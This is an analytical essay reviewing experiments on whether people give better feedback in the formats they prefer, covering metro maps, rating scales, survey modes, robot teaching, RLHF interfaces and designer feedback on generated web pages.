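Familiarity may be part of the reason. In an online survey by Roberts and colleagues, 649 people rated nine maps of the London Underground without planning any journeys. Octolinear maps averaged 64 out of 100 for usability, multilinear maps 39 and curved maps 30. Sixty-one people rated every octolinear map, including one that Roberts had deliberately drawn badly, above every non-octolinear map. But in a separate experiment, Roberts and Vaeng (2016) found that people planned journeys faster with the map rated least usable, a curved one, than with its octolinear equivalent, which had the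 fourth-highest rating.

The people who used the Berlin maps also rated three London maps, and they favored the octolinear design much more strongly for London than for Berlin. Familiarity could explain the difference, since most had never been to Berlin, whereas the London map is famous in Britain. But they had also just used the Berlin maps and not the London ones, so practice might have made them more tolerant of the unusual Berlin designs.

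The online survey also contains some evidence against the familiarity explanation. Octolinear rail maps are less common in North America than in Britain or Germany, yet respondents from all three places ranked the designs similarly. This isn't decisive, because the researchers recruited through a map newsletter and similar websites, and North Americans who read about metro maps have probably seen many octolinear ones.

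A map's looks may also affect how usable people think it is. People in the survey distinguished between attractiveness and usability, rating curved maps higher for attractiveness (46 against 30) and multilinear maps higher for usability (39 against 28). Still, the Berlin map that people found least attractive also got the lowest usability rating, although they planned journeys just as quickly with it. Its looks may have lowered its usability rating, or people may have thought its irregular angles made it both less attractive and less usable.

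People may also mistake ease for accuracy, much as students felt sure they would remember material presented in their favorite style. The usability evidence for this is indirect. It suggests that people judge their own performance poorly, but doesn't show that a feeling of ease misleads them. In six of the data sets that Hornbæk and Law collected, people's assessments of their own accuracy had an average correlation of 0.22 with their actual accuracy, and the correlations in single studies ranged from −0.23 to 0.80. In five data sets, people's impressions of speed had an average correlation of 0.30 with measured time. Neither average is reliably different from zero.

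The best-supported explanation is that people can't tell how well they are doing, though none of these studies tested it directly. The map users weren't shown their times, and a ten-second difference is hard to notice when every journey is different. In the Paris experiment, people tended to choose the map on which they had planned the shorter trips (p = 0.054). This borderline result fits the explanation, because people can see on the map when a route is roundabout. Roberts and colleagues suggest showing people their times to see whether their preferences change. If people then switched to the faster map, familiarity and looks could not fully explain their preferences.

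### Which rating scales do people like?

Rating a restaurant is more like rating a chatbot's answer than planning a train journey is. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, to rate a store or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five things, such as cleanliness and promptness of service, on 11 scales. Ten had 2 to 11 points, and on the last one people wrote a number from 0 to 100. They then scored each scale out of 100 for how easy it was, how quick it was, and how adequately it let them express their feelings. One to three weeks later, 129 of them did it all again.

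Some of the results are below. Repeatability is the correlation between the first and second set of ratings.

| Points on the scale | Repeatability | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

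Which scale people preferred depended on the question. They rated the three-point scale slightly quicker than any other, but it was the least repeatable. The 101-point scale was rated the most expressive, although it was significantly less repeatable than the eight- and nine-point scales (both 0.94). On all three questions together, people liked the 10-point scale best, followed closely by the seven- and nine-point scales. These were also among the most repeatable, so overall preference was a good guide to repeatability.

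Preston and Colman measured repeatability with a correlation, not by counting identical answers. This explains why short scales were less repeatable, even though fewer options make it easier to repeat an answer by chance. A correlation is high when the people who gave higher ratings the first time do so again. With only two points, a good restaurant and an excellent one get the same rating, and one changed answer has a large effect on the correlation.

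All of this concerns the format effect. The table shows that seven-point scales are more repeatable than three-point scales for people in general, but not whether people who prefer three-point scales are unusually consistent when they use them. Preston and Colman could have tested this, because every participant used each scale twice and gave an opinion of it, but they compared only the averages.

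### Surveys by mail, web and telephone

Smyth, Olson and Kasabian (2014), in *The Effect of Answering in a Preferred Versus a Non-Preferred Survey Mode*, came closer to testing the matching claim. A "mode" is the way a survey reaches people, such as by mail or telephone. In 2008, researchers telephoned 1,811 people in Nebraska and asked which mode they preferred. A year later they invited 1,229 of them to take another survey and randomly assigned them to answer by mail, on the web, or by one with the other as a fallback. The analysis covers 559 people, 136 of whom answered in the mode they had said they preferred.

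The researchers expected the other 423 to take more shortcuts, because coping with an unwelcome mode would leave them less energy for the questions. They tested this by randomly varying the layout of some questions to make shortcuts more or less tempting. One question listed seven ways people might have cut their spending. Half the respondents had to answer yes or no to each, and the other half could tick all that applied, which makes it easier to skim the list. Another asked people to write down their biggest challenges for the coming year in either a small or a large box. A large box suggests the researchers want a long answer, which may tempt people to skip the question.

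| | Preferred mode | Other mode |
|---|---|---|
| Items selected, yes/no layout | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| Items selected, tick-all layout | 1.74 | 1.33 |
| Items selected, both layouts | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Skipped the written question, small box | 16.7% | 6.8% |
| Skipped the written question, large box | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| Skipped the written question, both boxes | 11.7% | 12.5% |

People answering in a mode they did not prefer selected fewer items when they could skim the list, and they skipped the question with the large box more often. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither was significant among people answering in their preferred mode. Smyth and colleagues conclude that an unwelcome mode makes people more likely to take shortcuts when the layout allows it. In a third test, with a grid of questions, preference made no difference.

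The table supports a less favorable reading. With both layouts combined, people in their preferred mode selected almost the same number of items as the others and skipped the written question about equally often. They also reacted to the layouts about as strongly as the others did, but in the opposite direction. Their results may have missed significance only because the group was so small. In that group, 11 of 66 people skipped the small box and 5 of 70 skipped the large one. Smyth and colleagues say they can't easily isolate why people in their preferred mode ticked more items on the easily skimmed list. Giving everyone their preferred mode would not have produced more answers.

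The comparison group also limits what the study can show about matching. Of the 559 people, 324 had said they preferred an interview, by telephone or in person, which the second survey did not offer. They make up about three quarters of the people who answered in a mode they didn't prefer. If people who like interviews dislike writing, for example, they might handle a large box differently in any mode. People could also ignore the survey, and their willingness to answer depended on how it reached them. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but could not adjust for everything. When they compared people by the mode they had first received, whether or not they answered in it, the results were in the same direction but weaker.

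Smyth and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people are more likely to favor a survey mode when they are asked through it. In the 2008 telephone survey, 49% said they preferred their home phone. An annotator who has just spent an hour giving star ratings might likewise say she prefers that format, mainly because it is on her mind.

### A matching test inside a study of choice

The most informative experiment on rating formats is in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (Kutscher and Eid, 2024). Kutscher and Eid recruited 7,042 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers rated eight statements about their own lives, such as "I am optimistic about my future", on a randomly assigned scale with 4, 6 or 11 points. After some other questions, they chose one of the three scales and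 rated the same statements again.

The researchers could not measure accuracy because nobody knows how well each worker's life is really going. Instead, they used a statistical model to sort workers by how they used the scale. "Ordinary" users used most of the scale in the intended order, while others went mainly to the two ends or kept to one or two points near the top. With assigned scales, 40% to 46% of workers were ordinary users, depending on the length of the scale, compared with 55% to 58% with scales they had chosen.

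Kutscher and Eid present this as a benefit of letting people choose. But their figures for the first round, before anyone had chosen, also provide a test of whether matching helps. Workers were assigned a scale at random, and the assignment did not noticeably affect which scale they chose later. If matching helps, workers should have used the assigned scale better when it was the one they later chose. The table gives the share of ordinary users in the first round.

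| Scale chosen later | Assigned 4 points | Assigned 6 points | Assigned 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 45.4% | 38.1% | 35.7% |
| 6 points | 44.8% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| 11 points | 42.0% | 41.5% | 42.6% |

The top row fits the matching claim. Workers who later chose four points did worst when they had to use 11, where they were about 8 percentage points behind everyone else. With 541 such workers, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is one of several possible comparisons in the table. The other two rows show almost no benefit from matching. Workers who later chose six points did no better with six, and those who chose 11 did about equally well with all three scales. People who prefer a short scale may therefore find long scales hard to use, but we can infer little from a preference for a long scale.

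Even this result doesn't support giving people their preferred scale. The figures imply that 43.5% of people would have been ordinary users if everyone had used the scale they later chose, compared with 44.1% if everyone had used the four-point scale. As in the earlier example of comparisons and ratings, people's preferences can be informative even when giving everyone the same format works as well.

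These results don't show that four points are best. The model sorted users of the four-point scale into three groups and users of the longer scales into four, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. After the researchers corrected for differences in how people used the scales, the four-point scale also had the lowest reliability, at 0.67 against 0.72 for 11 points. This agrees with the low repeatability of short scales among the restaurant customers.

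Matching workers to their preferred scale probably had little to do with the improvement in the second round. About a third of the workers chose the scale they had already used and answered the same statements again. The share of ordinary users among them rose by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 16 points among workers who switched. If moving to a preferred scale had caused the improvement, the workers who switched should have gained far more than those who stayed.

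The gain could come from choosing the scale, but it could equally come from answering a second time. Kutscher and Eid had no group that answered twice without choosing, and they recommend including such groups in future studies. Their conclusion that self-chosen scales produce better data is plausible but goes further than this design supports.

### When is a preference worth asking about?

People's preferences should be more informative if they have used both options and can see how well they did with each. There is limited evidence that each condition matters.

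Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, had 12 people look up customers' account numbers in three ways: typing a name, clicking through a two-level menu, and scrolling through a list. Five of the 12 rated the list best, but the menu was fastest. How closely participants' ratings matched their speeds varied with how many kinds of software they knew and how long they had used computers regularly. Kissel suggests that people with more computer experience may make the best evaluators. But with 12 people and many possible predictors, a strong relationship can easily turn up by chance.

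Trying both options does not by itself lead people to prefer the one they work faster with. Everyone in the Paris experiment had used both maps before choosing, and their choices still had no relation to their speed. They had planned only four journeys with each map, but even a hundred might teach them little about their speed if they never saw how long each one took.

People do seem to notice large differences. All 12 of Kissel's participants gave their lowest rating to typing, which was also the slowest method. Typing out every name is an obvious nuisance, while the difference between a menu and a list is easy to miss. Following their preferences may therefore help people avoid formats that are plainly bad for them, but not choose between two reasonable ones. The workers who avoided long scales after struggling with them would fit this pattern.

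Annotators on a typical AI project seem unlikely to meet either condition. In the usual training sequence, they choose the better of two answers, so an annotator may have done thousands of comparisons and never edited anything. If asked whether she would rather edit, she would be more like the people who rated London maps without ever having planned a journey with them. The paid annotators who compared, commented on and rewrote summaries of Reddit posts had at least used several formats.

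It is harder to show judges the results of their feedback. A reward model is trained on many people's comparisons, so nobody can show a judge which later answers resulted from hers. She also can't easily notice that her choices are inconsistent unless the software shows her the earlier ones. Edits are a partial exception, because she can reread the corrected summary, but she may still miss errors in it. If she fixes a clumsy phrase and leaves the sentence that wrongly says the tenant owes the rent, the summary will read better, and she may conclude that editing suits her.

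## Do the formats people find easiest give a machine better data?

People usually know whether a feedback format is tiring, even when they can't tell whether it makes them less accurate. Researchers who build systems that learn from people therefore often ask which format was easier, and some treat the answer as a sign of which will produce better data. This is plausible, because someone struggling with an awkward slider has less attention left for what she is judging and so should make more mistakes.

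### Four ways to teach a machine

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) compared how four feedback formats feel to use. Half of their 144 participants, all online workers, worked on simulated spacecraft landings and half on photo captions. Everyone answered five questions in each format, and the order varied from person to person. People demonstrated by flying the lander themselves or typing a caption. They labelled a landing or caption with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and compared two by picking the better one. They marked the best part by selecting the best stretch of a landing video or the areas of a photo that best justified its caption.

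While they worked, people had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slow reactions suggest a high cognitive load, with little attention left over from the main task. After using each format, people rated how much mental effort it had taken, and at the end they ranked all four formats. The table gives the two rankings and the statistically significant differences.

| | Lunar landings | Photo captions |
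|---|---|---|
| Order of preference | Demonstrate, compare, label, mark | Label, compare, demonstrate, mark |
| Effort people reported | Highest for marking; higher for comparing than labelling | Highest for marking |
| Reactions to the circle | Slower when demonstrating than when labelling | Fastest when marking |
| Time per answer | Longest for marking, then comparing | Longest for marking |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrating and labelling than for the other two | Highest for demonstrating, then labelling |

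Marking ranked last in both tasks, and people also found it the most frustrating. This fits evidence from usability studies that people notice plainly awkward designs. The order of the other formats differed between the tasks. Demonstrating was the favorite for landings but came third for captions, perhaps because flying a lander is more fun than typing captions. Different people did the two tasks, so the results don't show whether any one person's preference would change between them. Still, a developer can't assume that annotators who like demonstrating in one project will like it in the next.

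People sometimes preferred a format that they found harder or felt less sure about. With landings, they ranked comparing above labelling, although comparing took longer, felt harder and left them less confident. With captions, they were most confident in those they had written themselves, but preferred labelling or comparing captions to writing them. Asking annotators which format is easiest may therefore produce a different answer from asking which they would like to use.

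The two measures of load also gave conflicting results. People said that marking photos took the most effort, but they reacted to the pink circle faster while marking than in any other format. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on the hard questions and so had more opportunities to respond to the circle. If so, the reaction times make marking look easier than it was. People may also call a format effortful when it is merely slow and annoying. A developer seeking the format with the lowest load would have rejected marking based on reported effort but chosen it based on reaction time.

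None of this shows which format gave the best data, because Koppol and colleagues never scored the answers for accuracy. They estimated performance from how long people took and how confident they said they were. They could have scored many of the answers, because they had made the landings themselves, half of them successes and half failures, and a thumbs-up for a crash was wrong.

Response time and confidence are weak substitutes for that kind of check. A slow answer can come from confusion or from care. Confidence depends on the question as well as the format, since even a good judge will be unsure when choosing between two nearly identical landings. A wrong choice there also does little harm, because the two landings deserve nearly the same score. Someone who types her own caption may feel confident only because she hasn't seen an alternative.

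### Does less effort mean better data?

Other researchers have argued for a format because it takes little effort. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, present a method that learns from ratings. They say people need less effort and have more success when they rate, and they cite *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which compared ratings with pairwise comparisons. That success may be only the participants' own opinion, since the questionnaire asked them which format they were "able to better accomplish the task" with.

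Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate clips of simulated robots. Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is good evidence that rating clips isn't hard. But they used the rating scale very differently. One person might sort the clips into 4 levels and another into 12, and people often gave different ratings to clips with almost identical simulator scores. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in taste, and the new method still learned well from the ratings. But the low workload score didn't reflect how much the ratings varied, and because the study had no second format, we can't tell whether a more demanding one would have done better.

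Another experiment shows more directly what a measure of effort can miss. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. Participants always gave feedback by choosing the better of two movements, but the way the software picked the pairs varied. The software had already been given some demonstrations that neglected one aspect of the task, such as staying away from the laptop. In half of the conditions, it discarded what it had inferred about that aspect and focused its questions there.

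The software learned what people wanted much better in those conditions, but people's reported workload was practically unchanged (p = 0.985). Ten easy questions feel much the same to answer whether or not they are about the right thing. Part of the improvement came from discarding a mistaken belief rather than from the answers, so it doesn't measure answer quality alone.

Workload is still relevant, though. In other conditions, the software told people which aspect to concentrate on, and this both reduced their workload and improved what the software learned. Lower effort can accompany better data when the same change causes both, but we can't infer one from the other without checking.

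Some of a format's workload may also have nothing to do with judgement. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with an earlier group who had taught a robot by moving its arm by hand. Physical demand was far higher for demonstrations (31.7 against 3.8), but workloads were similar when it was excluded (22.7 and 20.1). Someone who says that demonstrating is harder may mean that her arm is tired, which is little evidence of how well she demonstrates.

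### Teaching a robot with stars or comparisons

Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, recorded both what people thought of a feedback format and what a machine learned from it. Thirty people in Bielefeld, Germany, taught a humanoid robot called Pepper to play cup-and-ball, in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Half of them, chosen at random, rated each attempt from one to five stars. The others watched two attempts and picked the better one. The lesson ended after 80 attempts or five catches in a row.

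Comparisons worked better than star ratings. With comparisons, the robot made its first catch after about 19 attempts on average, compared with 36 for star ratings, and it caught the ball in 30% of all attempts, compared with 18%.

The participants' questionnaire answers alone would have given Hindemith and colleagues no reason to recommend comparisons. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of seven measures, including enjoyment, workload and usability. On average, the people who gave stars rated their robot as slightly more successful (4.2 out of 5, against 3.7), though that gap could easily be chance. Nine people who gave stars and ten who made comparisons said they had made mistakes in their feedback.

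The formats also used different learning methods, which could explain the result. With stars, the software waited for ten ratings, then averaged the ten movements, giving more weight to those with more stars. With comparisons, it tried two opposite changes to the current movement and kept whichever the person preferred. To find out whether the second method was better in itself, Hindemith and colleagues reran both methods without people, using cameras to measure how close the ball came to the cup.

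| | Method for stars | Method for comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First catch, with people | Attempt 36 | Attempt 19 |
| First catch, with cameras | Attempt 24 | Attempt 28 |
| Share of catches, with people | 18% | 30% |
| Share of catches, with cameras | 25% | 19% |

With cameras, the method for stars had the higher share of catches, and the difference in first catches was not significant. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people are better at comparing than at rating. Their follow-up makes it unlikely that the learning method explains the advantage of comparisons.

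However, the cameras gave the software an exact distance for every attempt, while people could only choose from one to five stars. Even a perfect judge using five stars might have taught the robot more slowly than the cameras did. So the experiment can't separate the effect of people's mistakes from the effect of the coarse scale.

Interviews suggest that people's rating habits were at least part of the problem. Several people who gave stars at first gave five when the ball came close to the cup, but later gave five only for a catch, so the same movement could get a different rating later in the session. Two people gave generous ratings to motivate the robot. Comparing two attempts largely prevents both habits, because ranking one attempt higher means ranking the other lower.

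The result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that comparisons gave more reliable rankings than ratings did when experts judged paintings. One experiment measured agreement and the other measured learning, so together they are stronger evidence for a format effect than either is alone.

### A harder format that may work better

Comparing two clips at a time is simple but slow. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that arranges clips of a robot's behavior in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. A person selects two groups of clips and says which is better, and the software turns that answer into several pairwise preferences.

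Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work spent 21 minutes with each of the two interfaces, teaching a simulated one-legged robot to move right. The simulator can score this task exactly, so the researchers could count wrong preferences as well as measure how well the trained robot performed.

| | Pairwise | Groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | | 86.7% more |
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
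| Average score of the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |
| Better result of the two | 3 people | 7 people |

On average, people found the pairwise interface easier to use, but it did worse in this experiment than the groupwise one, which they rated as more useful and more efficient. The participant who scored highest with the groupwise interface still described it as "more cognitively demanding".

The size of this difference is uncertain. Kompatscher and colleagues say that their sample was too small to claim statistical significance, and a fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten flips about 17% of the time. They also describe the order of the sessions inconsistently, writing that the first used the pairwise interface and the second the groupwise one, but also that they varied the order between participants. If everyone started with pairwise comparisons, practice at judging the robot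 could account for some of the improvement. The half hour of training everyone had beforehand would reduce this effect but not remove it.

The groupwise interface probably did better because people gave more preferences in the same time, rather than because of the small difference in error rates. For every 100 preferences people gave in the pairwise format, about 13 were wrong. In the same time, they gave about 187 in the groupwise format, of which about 20 were wrong. That left about 167 correct preferences, compared with about 87 in the pairwise format.

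Kompatscher and colleagues found something similar in simulations. When the number of preferences was the same in each format and the software chose what to compare, groupwise comparisons did worse than pairwise ones. When the simulated judge could choose the groups, groupwise comparisons did somewhat better, though not significantly. However, the judge had access to the true scores when choosing, which no real person has.

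The choice of what to compare matters because the easiest comparisons can be the least useful. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot that is supposed to walk but at first mostly falls over. Anyone can see that standing is better than lying on the ground, but if people make only comparisons like that, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still, which takes more thought to judge. A format that encourages people to look for such cases may tire them more because they are providing more information.

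### Six interfaces for summaries and photos

The figures from the largest of these experiments only partly support its clear conclusion. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in 2026) analyzes data from 360 people, each of whom used one of six interfaces. Half of them helped software adjust its summaries of news articles, and the other half helped it adjust the colors of photographs. After each round of feedback, the software changed its settings and offered new results, until the person was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

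Two of the interfaces used sliders, one for rating a single result and the other for rating several. In the third, people chose between two results or marked them as tied. In the fourth, they ranked several results without ties, and in the fifth, they could include ties in the ranking. The sixth was a hybrid in which people placed several results in boxes running from "Terrible" to "Excellent", which gave both a ranking and ratings.

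Ou and colleagues conclude that the hybrid beat every other interface in both tasks. They base this on utility, meaning how much the person seems to like the results. With sliders, people rate this themselves, while with choices and rankings, the software estimates it from their answers. The table shows estimated utility relative to the hybrid and people's average satisfaction out of 100. The satisfaction figures are calculated from the published regression results.

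| | Summaries: utility | Summaries: satisfaction | Photos: utility | Photos: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0 | 64.7 | 0 | 60.1 |
| Choice between two | +0.229 | 69.3 | −0.170 | 58.2 |
| Strict ranking | −0.007 | 57.6 | −0.061 | 61.6 |
| Ranking with ties | −0.024 | 59.3 | −0.062 | 64.3 |

The results for photos support the conclusion, because the hybrid had significantly higher utility than all three alternatives in the table and both kinds of slider. The results for summaries do not. The choice between two had significantly higher utility than the hybrid there, and neither ranking differed significantly from it. The hybrid clearly beat only the single slider.

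The article's satisfaction figures are also inconsistent. Its text gives ranking with ties an average of 73.7 for summaries, well above the choice between two, and concludes that people preferred interfaces that showed several results at once. But its regression results give 59.3, well below the choice between two. For photos, ranking with ties does score higher.

Even the accurate figures are hard to interpret. The software estimates what people like from their feedback, so that estimate can't serve as an independent check on the feedback. The sliders, the choice between two and the rankings also used different versions of the learning method. Ou and colleagues showed that each version beat random search on artificial problems, but not that they all learn equally well from people.

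The summaries were also scored on a more independent measure, their overlap with a summary written by a person. They showed no significant improvement over the rounds on any of the four versions of this measure, though they did get shorter, which was part of the aim. Keeping the same overlap in fewer words is some improvement, and people may have wanted something different from the written summary. But these results are weak evidence that any of the interfaces taught the software to summarise better.

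Satisfaction didn't follow the software's estimates closely either. With photos, the hybrid had the highest estimated utility, but people who used it were no more satisfied than the others. They did rate their own feedback as clearer (82.8 out of 100) than people who chose between two photos rated theirs (68.9). The satisfaction questions were also mostly about the final result, such as whether it matched the person's expectations, so a high score could mean that the software had done well rather than that the person had enjoyed using the interface.

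Among the four interfaces in the table, choosing between two items did best on both measures for summaries and worst on both for photos. This may be because people can take in several photos at a glance but have to read each summary, though Ou and colleagues did not test this explanation. If the best format depends on the material, a developer can't choose one format for every project.

### A better format is not a better match

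These experiments give reasonable evidence that the format of feedback affects its quality. People taught the robot better with comparisons than with stars, and probably taught the simulated one better with groups than with pairs. The effect seems to vary with the task, as people's preferences did in the experiment with landings and captions. That could make preferences look more informative than they are. Suppose everyone prefers to choose between two summaries but to rank several photos, and everyone also gives better feedback that way. Preference would then predict quality across the two tasks, but the developer could use the better format for each task without asking anyone what they prefer.

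Testing the matching claim requires comparing how well the same person, or people with the same preference, did in a preferred format and in another one. None of the main experiments reported this comparison.

| | Each person used several formats | Researchers asked for a preference | Researchers measured the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppol and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hindemith and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
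| Ou and colleagues | No | No | Mostly by the software's own estimates |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Yes | Through ratings of each interface | Yes |

Each person in the experiment with six interfaces used only one, so their satisfaction with it doesn't show that they preferred it to the others. Someone who rated the robot with stars might have preferred comparisons if she had seen them. Even a perfect relationship between satisfaction and results in this experiment therefore wouldn't show whether matching people to the format they prefer improves their feedback.

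The experiment with groups of clips came closest to showing a crossover, in which people give better data in the format they prefer. One of its ten participants, unlike the rest, thought the groupwise interface was inefficient and the pairwise one was efficient because it offered only three options. Three participants got better results with pairwise comparisons. If the people who liked pairwise comparisons were the ones who did better with them, that would hint at a crossover, but Kompatscher and colleagues do not report whether they were.

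It would be only a hint in any case, because each person's result came from one training session per interface, and training depends partly on luck. In simulations with the same one-legged robot, five runs of the same pairwise method scored 1221 on average, with a standard deviation of 471. Chance could therefore explain why three of the ten people did better with pairwise comparisons. The participant with the highest groupwise score also had the second-highest pairwise score, which looks more like general skill than a good match between person and format.

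Koppol and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. They recorded people's answers as well as their rankings, so they could check whether people who ranked comparing above labelling were relatively more accurate when they compared landings. Each person's accuracy would be very uncertain, with only five questions per format, but the test could average over 72 people. If half preferred each format and they answered about 80% of the questions correctly, the margin of error on the benefit of using people's preferred format would be about 6 percentage points at best, so the test could detect only a large benefit.

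## Do experts give better feedback in the formats they use at work?

Most people in these experiments had little practice with any of the formats, but professionals may have spent years giving feedback in one format and seeing the results. If matching the format to the person improves anyone's feedback, it should improve theirs.

Designers are a good test case because they seldom choose between two finished screens at work. More often, they write comments, draw on a screenshot or fix the layout themselves. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* that AI developers should collect designers' feedback in these formats. Their experiment at Apple provides the strongest support for matching the feedback format to the person giving it.

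### Four ways to give feedback on a screen

Wu and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-Coder write web pages from short descriptions. Twenty-one designers, with 2 to more than 30 years of experience, then used each of four interfaces for ten and a half minutes, in random order.

The reward model in this experiment learns from pairs of screens with one labelled as better, so the researchers had to turn all the feedback into such pairs. Ranking produced them directly, since designers picked the better of two screens. When commenting, designers typed a list of criticisms of one screen, the language model rewrote the page to address them, and the researchers labelled the new version as better. Sketching worked the same way, except that designers attached each comment to a box or point they drew on the screenshot, and the language model received each comment with the code for that part of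 the page. When revising, designers changed the page themselves in design software, and their version counted as better than the original.

Six members of the research team then checked a sample of the pairs by picking the better-designed screen in each. They didn't know which format the pair came from or which screen had the "better" label. The table shows how often their picks matched the label, and the share of working time the designers said they spent on similar tasks.

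| | Ranking | Commenting | Sketching | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working time | 9% | 26% | 26% | 33% |
| Pairs collected | 1,063 | 152 | 181 | 64 |
| Judges agreed with the label | 49.2% | 57.3% | 63.6% | 76.1% |

Finally, Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each format's pairs and used each one to train a new version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Six members of the team compared pages from the resulting models, again without knowing which model had made which page. The version trained on sketches did best, followed by the one trained on revisions, though the gap between them was not statistically significant. Both beat the original model. The versions trained on comments and rankings did slightly worse than the original, with rankings last, but neither decline was statistically significant.

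The reward model trained on just 181 sketches also improved two other models. One of them, Qwen3-Coder, then produced pages that the judges preferred to GPT-5's.

### How much does familiarity explain?

The formats designers use most at work also produced the pairs that judges agreed with most. But with only four formats, chance alone would rank the most familiar one first and the least familiar one last about one time in 12.

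These figures are also averages over all the designers, so we can't use them to test the matching claim. Wu and colleagues asked each designer about her work and had her use all four formats, which is the right kind of data for checking whether designers who mostly revise at work did relatively better at revising. But the average designer made only three revisions, far too few to show how good she was at revising.

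Familiarity is also only a rough guide to preference, because employers and deadlines often determine which formats people use at work. A designer might spend a third of her week revising and wish it were less. In the experiment, every designer had to use every format, so the results don't show which formats designers would have chosen or whether having a choice would have improved their feedback.

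The commenting result fits the familiarity explanation least well. Designers said they spent as much time commenting as sketching, yet only sketching improved the model. This may be partly due to the language model's limits. Comments made in the commenting interface were often broad, such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy", while those attached to a sketch were more like "make this text larger", which is much easier for a language model to act on. Wu and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of comments.

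If they are right, the designers may have been equally good at both formats, with the difference arising after they had finished giving feedback. The judges' agreement with comment pairs therefore partly measures how well the language model repaired the pages. The judges preferred the original page to the model's revision in about 43% of their ratings of these pairs.

Correcting machine translations is an established part of translators' work. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten students, eight of them studying translation or interpreting, reviewed machine translations of TED talks from English into German. For some sentences they corrected the translation, and for others they only marked the wrong words, which was a much less common way of working.

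The students were more consistent when correcting than when marking. Their agreement with each other about how much of a sentence was wrong was 0.54 for correcting and 0.20 for marking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.82 for correcting and 0.52 for marking. Six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting, although the students chose marking for 62% of sentences when they could use either.

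Yet the two formats improved the translation system about equally. Three bilingual raters compared its new translations with the original system's where the two differed. They judged 65.2% of the new ones at least as good after training on corrections, and 64% after training on markings.

Professional habits may also cause some errors, as translators used to improving sentences may rewrite ones that need no changes. When correcting, the students left only 3 sentences unchanged out of more than a thousand, compared with 273 when marking. They reworded translations that were already adequate and sometimes missed real mistakes. For example, the original system had turned the name of a program, "cadnano", into "Caboano", and the wrong name was still there after correction.

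Edits by professional writers can be useful feedback. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on AI-written paragraphs, expert writers' edits of them, and quality scores for both versions. Their best reward model picked the better text in 74% of pairs on a benchmark of writing quality, where leading language models did little better than guessing. But the study didn't compare these edits with rankings or comments from the same writers, so it can't show whether editing suited them better than another format.

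### Close pairs and repaired pairs

The four agreement figures in the designer study also come from pairs of pages that differ in difficulty. For each description, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote 32 pages, and a scoring program kept the best 8. Designers ranked random pairs of these 8, so they rarely saw an obviously bad page. A revision pair consists of a flawed page and the same page after a designer had spent about three and a half minutes repairing it. Judges should find revision pairs easier to compare, regardless of who made the repair or how well she knew the software.

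Agreement can depend heavily on how difficult the comparison is. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, AI-generated labels matched the consensus of four people for 77.4% of pairs on which three AI judges had been unanimous, and for 57.9% of pairs on which the judges had split two to one. All of these were pairwise comparisons, so the format can't explain the gap of almost 20 points. For comparison, the gap between ranking and revising in the designer study was 27 points. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people judging long AI-written answers also agreed less when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more when the comparison included only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

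Designers' rankings also look better in *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), where 20 professional designers each compared the same 600 pairs of app screens. The paper describes no step that discarded the weaker screens. Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, about the same as the figure for sketching at Apple. The designers and screens were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the 49.2% for ranking at Apple reflects the choice of screens as well as the format.

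Agreement in that study varied by screen type, averaging 72% for forms but only about 54% to 57% for login pages and media players. It tended to be higher for types where designers more often called one screen "much better" (r = 0.77).

Low agreement can also come from differences in taste. Peng and colleagues asked designers to explain their choices on the most disputed pairs, and found that they differed over whether they liked dark or light themes and how much they wanted on the screen. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted her later choices better than a model trained on 20 times as much data from all the designers. Her rankings therefore contained information about what she liked, even if a judge with different taste would have disagreed with many of them.

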